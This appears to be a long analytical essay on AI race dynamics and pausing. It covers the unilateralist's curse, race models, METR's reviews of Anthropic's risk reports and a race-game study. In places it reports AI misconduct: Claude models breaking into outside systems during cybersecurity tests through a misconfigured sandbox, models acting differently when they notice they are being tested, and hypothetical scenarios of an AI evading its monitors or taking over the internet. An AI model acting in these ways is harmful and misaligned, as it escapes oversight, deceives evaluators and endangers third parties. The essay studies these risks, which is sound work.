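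Barnett said that the case for catastrophe lacked firm evidence from real AI systems. The incidents of 2026 have since provided some, although they don't show that catastrophe is likely. His fear of a lasting ban has also become more plausible, because political resistance to AI has grown and American state lawmakers are restricting data centers at a record pace. But he and Belrose were mainly criticizing government-imposed pauses. A company that stops alone can't impose a ban on others, and its rivals would use better chips as they appeared.

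In a November 2026 post, a writer using the name wolajacy argued that a pause would end the investment that drives AI progress. If so, a pause could become permanent without any law. Investment would certainly fall, but whether it ended would depend on what investors expected next. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) considers an international pause starting in 2028, with significant development expected to resume in 2030. That expectation would give investors a reason to keep some money in AI, and companies could still sell their existing models. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* claims that stopping AI would remove the source of nearly all growth. If AI is close to that valuable, investors would be eager to return. A company that paused alone would be at greater risk, because its investors could move to a rival.

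### Whether the danger is close

Nicholas Decker thinks it is too early to stop. He doesn't believe AI could plausibly wipe out humanity before late 2029, three years after he was writing. He thinks the most likely danger is an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades its AI monitors long enough to do great harm, perhaps by making biological weapons or convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack.

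Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so he and Decker could both be right. Decker's claim is harder to reconcile with Amodei's warning, reported in Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover needn't kill anyone, but it could make later attempts to control AI much harder. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

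Three years may also be too little time. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, waiting until an AI could kill everyone would leave too little time to make it safe. Decker's estimate supports building now only if developers could finish the necessary safety work after building much more capable systems.

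## Whether a developer can trust its own judgement of safety

Building AGI without delay is justified only if the risk is low, and a plan to race first and pause later works only if the company recognizes when to stop. Both approaches depend on the developer's own estimate of how dangerous its AI is. Even an honest, careful estimate can be wrong. When several developers each act on their own estimates, the one that most underestimates the danger can put everyone at risk.

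*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

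### More developers, more mistakes

In the paper's model, each of N developers wants to build only if building is good for the world. None of them knows the true value of building, V. Each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of the others' errors. Each then builds if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the chance that at least one developer wrongly builds is

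1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

In the earlier example, waiting was worth 0.95 and building AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe was worth 0.8. If nobody else would have built, building therefore loses 0.15, and a developer should build only if the risk is below 5%. If developers' risk estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the true value of building is one standard deviation below that of waiting. A developer would then wrongly build if it underestimated the risk by more than 15 points.

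A single developer makes that mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it is 29% with two developers, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The chance rises because each extra developer is another opportunity for a large error, even though nobody in the model is greedy or leans towards optimism.

Real errors could easily be larger than 15 points. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If the errors had a standard deviation of 30 points, a single developer would wrongly build 31% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84% of the time.

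This argument doesn't show that AGI is too dangerous to build. If building it would do more good than harm, it's good that somebody will almost certainly go ahead, because one or two overcautious developers can't prevent it. The unilateralist's curse matters only if AGI might do more harm than good, and people who want to build without delay think it won't. But if they are wrong, letting each developer decide for itself is a poor way to discover the mistake, because somebody will almost certainly go ahead anyway.

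### The developer that goes first

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field whose value none of them knows. Their estimates may be right on average, but the highest bidder wins the field and has probably overestimated its value. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

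The developer most willing to build AGI is in the winner's position. If the true risk is 20% and developers' errors are the size given above, the lower of two estimates is typically about 12%, and the lowest of five is about 3%. So the developer that goes first has probably underestimated the danger more than the others have, even if it is normally just as good at estimating.

Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. A developer could do the same by asking what the risk would probably be if it were the only one that thought building was safe. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when good and bad projects are equally common and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. A lone developer should act on any positive estimate of a project's value. With two developers, each should act only if its estimate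 is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, the threshold is one standard deviation.

With that higher bar, the chance that any of four developers builds the bad project above falls from 50% to 9%. The drawback is fairly small, because a project truly worth one standard deviation would still go ahead 94% of the time.

Learning what the other developers think also makes a large difference. Suppose a developer in the same setting has an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Its best guess of the true value should be only half that, because high estimates are often partly luck. If it then learns that four other developers all got negative estimates, its best guess should fall to about half a standard deviation below zero, and it shouldn't build.

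Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often make this correction in practice. It requires a developer to know how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are. An AGI developer may also need better tests before it can make the correction. If it needs the risk to be below 5% and its estimates are typically off by 15 points, even an estimate of zero leaves a margin of only 5 points.

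The race also hides what other developers think about safety. In the model, a developer that holds back reveals that it found the project too dangerous. But the leading AI companies are all building, partly because they fear falling behind, so a developer shouldn't take its rivals' activity as evidence that they think building is safe.

### Deciding as a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good, and who could act alone on everyone's behalf, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

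The paper describes three ways to apply it. Developers can share data and reasoning until they agree. Each can correct its own estimate for the possibility that it is the outlier, as above. Or they can follow a group rule while keeping their own opinions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule might be an existing law or a majority vote, and developers that can't communicate could each imagine how such a vote would go. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would also remove the curse, but nobody is likely to accept it.

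The 1974 moratorium on combining DNA was one such group procedure. It lasted until February 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

The table compares several rules for five developers. In the first two columns of results, building is one standard deviation worse than waiting, and in the last column it is one standard deviation better. A correlation of 0.5 means half of the variance in the developers' errors comes from something they share.

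| How the five decide | Wrongly build, independent errors | Wrongly build, errors correlated at 0.5 | Wrongly hold back, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| One of them, picked in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| Average the estimates | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Build only if all five agree | Under 0.1% | 1.5% | 58% |

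Averaging developers' estimates works well when their errors are independent, because the errors largely cancel. The average of five estimates has a typical error 45% as large as a single developer's. If the errors are correlated, the shared part remains however many developers take part. At a correlation of 0.5, the average would still be wrong 8% of the time even with an unlimited number of developers.

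Correlation also weakens the curse, because developers that make the same mistakes are less likely to include one extreme optimist, so the first row falls from 58% to 41%. Averaging is still much safer than letting each developer decide alone, but it cuts the danger to about a quarter instead of nearly removing it.

AI developers' errors in judging safety are probably quite strongly correlated, because developers train their models in similar ways, rely on similar tests, and hire people from one another. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that models may notice when they are being tested, which could make the results less reliable. If models behave better during tests, every developer that uses such tests will underestimate the danger.

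A fault in shared equipment can have the same effect. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Several developers using that partner's tests could have drawn the same wrong conclusions.

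### Vetoes, values and profits

The curse reverses when any one of several actors can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the last row of the table, five developers with a veto each would stop a good project 58% of the time. Someone who worries about overregulation could reasonably fear the same result if each new model needed approval from many agencies.

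If a pause needs every developer to take part, any one of them can prevent it, so the decision falls to the developer that thinks AGI is safest. A developer that stops by itself decides only for itself, because its rivals can carry on. If it has overestimated the danger, the world loses one company's work for a while.

Developers may also disagree because they want different things. Two developers who both put the risk at 10% could reach opposite decisions if one counts only people alive today and the other gives weight to future generations. Sharing data wouldn't resolve that disagreement. They could vote or average their valuations, but the result would be a compromise between their values and wouldn't bring them closer to the true value of building AGI.

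Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, thinks such differences explain why companies appear to be racing. An AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers and wipe out their investors' money, so each company has good reason to take the risk seriously. Some go faster because they make different forecasts or care more about growth. Barnett concludes that developers aren't caught in a trap where all of them would prefer restraint.

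He may be right about their motives, but this is less reassuring than he suggests, because the unilateralist's curse doesn't require a conflict of interest. If companies go ahead because they honestly reach different forecasts, their situation is close to the one in the model, and the company with the most optimistic forecast will go furthest.

Commercial interest gives everyone at a frontier company reasons to hope that its models are safe, so the companies may all err towards judging their models safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft, treats this kind of optimism as a separate problem that raises the risk even when there is only one actor.

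Averaging developers' estimates doesn't correct a bias they all share. If every developer underestimates the risk by 7.5 points on top of its random error, the average of five estimates is wrong 13% of the time, compared with 1% without the bias. If the shared bias is 15 points, the average is wrong half of the time, however many developers are included. With an even larger bias, the average is wrong more often than a single estimate, because averaging reduces the random errors that would sometimes have made a developer cautious.

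Some people object to the principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the world benefits from people who act without everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks and dissidents have caused a lot of progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Similarly, an AI company's employees might vote against publishing evidence that one of its models is dangerous.

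The paper's answer is that the vote could include outsiders, who might well have backed Ellsberg. That helps with whistleblowers but makes the principle harder to apply, since somebody has to decide who gets a vote. The 2013 draft adds that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. If mafia bosses learned to defer to one another, their cartel would be more stable and everybody else would be worse off. AI companies that agreed among themselves how much risk to take could cause the same problem.

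The record of past mavericks is also a poor guide to AGI because nobody could undo a catastrophe that AGI caused. People can usually recover from a bad invention or a mistaken leak, so a society can tolerate many such failures for each success. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible.

### How far apart the estimates are

The model's developers disagree by about 15 points, but published estimates of AI risk differ by much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months debating threats to humanity. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The table compares results from the tournament and the survey with estimates from people mentioned earlier.

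| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | 0.4% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% | The same |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction from AI |
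| Amodei (Anthropic) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to 100% | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

The estimates differ partly because the questions did. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while the superforecasters also had to allow for the chance that nobody would. The first three estimates predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. But even people who answer the same question can still disagree widely. In a follow-up project, the institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

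Bostrom and colleagues warned that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know, so developers may be unable to reach agreement through deliberation. When estimates are far apart, the decision can depend on the rule for combining them. If five advisers put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their average is about 25% but their median is 10%. A developer that would accept a 15% risk should wait if it uses the average and build if it uses the median.

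Amodei and Hubinger give much higher figures in the table than the superforecasters, who have no stake in any AI company. One might expect commercial bias to have the opposite effect. People who join a frontier developer tend to believe that AI will become extremely powerful, which probably raises both their hopes and their fears.

The bias may instead appear when a developer compares its own AGI's safety with a rival's. A company has a strong incentive to favour itself in that comparison, and outsiders can't correct an estimate it doesn't publish.

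Experience won't necessarily show whose estimate of risk is right. Suppose one adviser says a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, another says 10%, and nothing happens. Both thought a catastrophe was unlikely, so the developer learns very little about which of them to trust next time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the danger from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

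Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with three linked claims. The company thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also thinks it very unlikely that its tests have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere. If a model did have such a flaw, Anthropic thinks the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that its models may notice when they are being tested more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

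On October 20, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

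The reason for a model's low risk matters more for the next model than for the ones under review. If good alignment training kept the risk low, it might work again, but if the models were just too weak to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance will disappear as they become more capable. People who agree that today's model is safe can therefore disagree about whether to build its successor.

METR's agreement is also weaker confirmation than a separate investigation would have been. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they shared any gaps in its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. The internal version did include examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

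Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show that merely preparing for an outside review can expose an error in a developer's own check. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside reviewer, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

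METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reasoning and has quite often accepted a conclusion while disputing the argument for it, as in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It was harsher in its May 2026 review, where it didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

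Anthropic's August report covered the same danger in later models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to limit a developer's discretion over safety decisions, but the developer regains much of that discretion if it also judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

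### Who judges, what they see and whether they can refuse

A vote among the frontier developers would leave out many of the people most worried about AGI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A researcher who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. They also give reasons to include everyone the decision would affect, and to exclude anyone who wants a vote but intends to ignore the result.

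Outside evaluators can bring in other views only if their errors differ from the developer's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR's do. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. People who share a social circle often share assumptions too. These ties don't make METR's reasoning wrong, though, and its published criticism of Anthropic suggests that it doesn't just approve whatever it sees.

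A single evaluator for the whole industry could more easily notice when one company is less careful than the rest. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a mistake in METR's methods could affect its assessments of all four companies, so several evaluators with different methods would be safer.

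Evaluators also need to see the evidence and be able to show it to others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the group extensive private data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, but they can't check it. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment of this sort.

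Evaluators who can't stop a project can protect people only by changing the developer's mind. In the model, a developer acting alone wrongly builds 16% of the time, and an evaluator it ignores doesn't lower that rate. If the evaluator has a veto and is as accurate as the developer, the rate falls to 2.5% when their errors are independent and to about 6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. METR has no veto, and Gyges says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

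Giving several evaluators a veto each would bring back the reverse curse and block too many good projects. A panel of five that needed four votes to approve would be a reasonable compromise. If the evaluators' errors were independent, the panel would wrongly approve the bad project in the example about 0.3% of the time and wrongly reject the good one about 18% of the time. This rule would be far too cautious for an ordinary product, but it is easier to defend for AGI, because a panel that wrongly refuses can vote again after six more months of tests, provided that nobody else has gone ahead in the meantime.

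## How far fear of a less careful rival raises the risk

A developer that judged the danger of its own AGI correctly might still do too little safety work because it feared losing to a rival. The examples so far have treated each developer's risk as a fixed number, such as 20% or 40%. In a race that number can rise, because a developer under pressure may shorten or skip its tests.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

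*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe.

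In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a catastrophe. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Every team knows it would lose everything in a catastrophe, so none of them ignores the danger.

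Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the most capable team leads the next by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can beat it only by choosing a level below s − d. Winning in that way is worth about s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore try to overtake if

s − d > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can't keep its place with a safety level above d/e, and safety can't exceed 1, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e.

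With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of catastrophe. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but winning that way would be worth slightly less to it than losing (just under 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises to 0.6, and with a lead of 0.5, the leader can take full precautions.

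Teams that dread a catastrophe can reach such a low level of safety by small steps, each of which makes sense as a reply to the last. Suppose both teams start at full safety and the follower is 0.1 behind. The follower cuts its safety to 0.89 and takes the lead. The leader cuts to 0.98 and takes it back, so the follower cuts to 0.87. They stop when the original leader reaches 0.2, because the follower then gains nothing by going lower.

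To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and µ. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the average risk of catastrophe is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

If µ is larger than e, the formula has an extra term, because some leads are then large enough for the leading team to take every precaution. The table uses µ = 1, so the largest possible gap in capability counts as much as dropping every precaution.

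| Enmity | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams | Risk with 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |

Adding teams raises the risk because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. The average lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. If there is no enmity between teams, there is no risk, however many compete.

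These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured a real developer's enmity and the results change when teams can't see each other's capabilities. They also depend on how much speed a team gains by cutting precautions. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, recklessness decides the race, and the teams take no precautions. If the most useful safety work takes little time, µ is large and the risk is much lower than in the table.

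### Enmity and suspicion

Enmity measures how much a developer would mind losing to a rival whose AI was safe. Many people at AI companies say they worry instead that the rival's AI would be unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues don't model this worry, but it is easy to add to their model and has the same effect as enmity.

In the earlier example, a developer expected an 80% chance of a safe outcome from its own AGI and 60% from its rival's. It therefore thought its rival only three quarters as likely to succeed. Suppose the follower in the race applies the same discount to the leader's precautions. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.75s(1 − e) to it. Even with no enmity, the follower will try to overtake unless s is at most 4d, exactly as if it had an enmity of 0.25. More generally, a follower that thinks the leader's precautions work only a fraction k as well as they should behaves as if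 its enmity were

1 − k(1 − e)

If two developers have a mild enmity of 0.2, and capabilities drawn from the same range as in the table, the average risk is 19%. If each also wrongly believes that the other's precautions work only three quarters as well as its own, each behaves as if its enmity were 0.4. The risk then nearly doubles, to 35%, even though both developers were equally careful to begin with.

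A leader can therefore make the race safer by convincing its rivals that its precautions work. A critic who calls the leader careless makes the race more dangerous if other developers believe the claim, even when the critic wants more safety.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack use the same rule for the leader's safety and study a scheme to reduce enmity, in which companies promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes so that losing the race matters less. If developers pledge half of these profits and value the donations as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

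In Bova and colleagues' model, companies often gain by signing a pledge, and they gain most when the race is most dangerous. To stop anyone from benefiting without signing, the pledge could take effect only once every competitor had joined. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise. A pledge also does not reduce suspicion. Even if it removed all enmity, two developers that each discounted the other's precautions by a quarter would still behave as if their enmity were 0.25.

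### Who pays for an accident

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is s times as fast. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, while its rival loses nothing. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so the more profitable behavior spreads.

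In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times sooner, which the model counts as earning s times as much, and each has a 1 − p chance of keeping its half. Developers are therefore better off if they all work safely when p is above

1 − 1/s

That isn't enough to make safe work spread, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face either kind of rival. Over one race against each, a safe developer wins half a prize in total. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, multiplied by s for its speed and by 1 − p for the risk of a setback. Safe work spreads only when p is above

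1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk is below 33%, unsafe work spreads and the developers earn more because of it. When the risk is above 78%, safe work spreads. Between those limits, unsafe work spreads although every developer would earn more if all were safe. With five developers, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four.

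Safety does better in a long race, where income from each round matters more than a distant prize. With the costs and benefits in Han and colleagues' main examples, and nobody checking for unsafe work, a developer can do well by starting safely and then copying its rival's last move. This strategy spreads once the risk is above 25%, though the developers as a group would earn more from unsafe work until the risk reached 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so their conclusion doesn't hold if an accident would also hurt many other people.

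They also consider what happens if an unsafe developer's setback hits its careful rival too. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because the careful rival was going to lose the prize anyway. In a long race it makes safety less attractive, because a careful developer also suffers from its rival's accidents. If the careful developer loses everything in the setback, the strategy of starting safely and then copying its rival spreads only when the risk is above 50%, instead of 25%.

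An AGI catastrophe is a loss of this shared kind, and it can have surprisingly little effect on a selfish developer's choice. Suppose a rival is certain to build AGI, the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins, and everyone would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A developer that stays out has an expected loss of 20. If it joins, it has the same expected loss but also an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 if all goes well, which adds 4. It should therefore join, even if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because its expected loss is the same either way. Tan's *The Suicide Region* shows formally that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision.

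A loss that falls only on the developer that causes a catastrophe doesn't cancel out. If that loss were 100, joining would be worth −6 and the developer should stay out. Any such loss above 40 would deter it. This supports making developers liable for harm, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the penalties would have to apply to risky conduct before a catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* uses similar reasoning to explain why companies might race for an AGI that they expect to do more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote the paper, says in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the paper's model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and devotes a larger share to speed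 when it has more competitors. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each company can put more into both speed and safety. Restricting computing power would therefore delay AGI, but could do harm in such a market.

The argument for joining assumes that one more racer does not change the total risk. In the example above, the developer should stay out if joining would raise the risk by more than about four percentage points, even though its rival is certain to build. So a developer that justifies racing by its rival's determination also has to show that its own entry adds very little risk.

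Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a company may delay releasing an AI to learn from a rival's experience first. Companies release too early when being first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when they use similar technology. Both conditions seem to hold for AGI. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a variation on the model of Han and colleagues and reaches a more hopeful result. It finds that unsafe work spreads less when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, and suggests that a regulator could influence the whole field by concentrating on those few.

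### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online game based on a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

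The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had got further won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A winner could then lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would get 61 on average if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. So pairs in the two riskier groups had a strong common interest in choosing Safe. Yet across all groups, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compares them with language models.

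Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had expected safer play at 90%. They also couldn't predict people's choices from their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe slightly more often than the other two.

The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams reason their way in small steps to dropping their precautions, with each cut prompting another.

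The paper's title refers to a different finding, that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. The evidence for this is weaker. It is strongest in rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and describe the results as exploratory.

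Part of the effect may also come from the game's rules rather than from fear of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra points at no risk. Companies losing a race to AGI have no such protection, since a catastrophe would hit them too.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%), while three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. The rival's earlier moves best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as they did people's, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap in progress and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

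In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. A model may also play plausibly without keeping track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

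Experiments like these can isolate a cause that would be hard to separate from other influences in a company. They give some evidence that people will match a rival's unsafe choices even when both would gain from restraint and neither especially likes risk. But we can't use them to estimate how many weeks of testing a company would give up if its rival were a month behind. The players had no colleagues who could object, no regulators and no reputation to protect, and their unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings. The language models' results are even less relevant, since Claude's caution in a game is no evidence about how Anthropic's managers would behave.

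### Whether racing serves a selfish actor

A developer that cares only about itself might still do better by staying out. Bova and colleagues give a formula for each team's expected payoff in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It can be applied to a third developer deciding whether to join two others before anyone knows who will be ahead. With capabilities drawn from the same range as before and an enmity of 0.2, the third developer's expected payoff is 0.65 if it stays out and 0.64 if it joins. With an enmity of 0.4, the payoff is 0.392 if it stays out and 0.399 if it joins. Joining becomes the better choice at an enmity of about 0.35.

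Suspicion can therefore bring another developer into the race. If all three developers have an enmity of 0.2 and trust each other's precautions, the third stays out and the risk of catastrophe is 19%. If each thinks the others' precautions work only three quarters as well as its own, they behave as if their enmity were 0.4. The risk from the original two then rises to 35%, and the third joins, raising it to 46%. The third developer adds those 11 percentage points for an expected gain of less than 0.01.

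Most writing on whether racing is selfishly rational is about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticizes the view that a country, usually the United States, should put speed first so that it gets AGI before its competitors. Supporters of this view think countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that AGI may be close and that the winner could dominate everyone else, but argues that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters think, partly because it can go wrong in several ways.

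Possible catastrophes include takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an aligned AGI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. The arguments for these dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one does not rule out the others. If racing raised each of five independent risks from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 10% to 23%.

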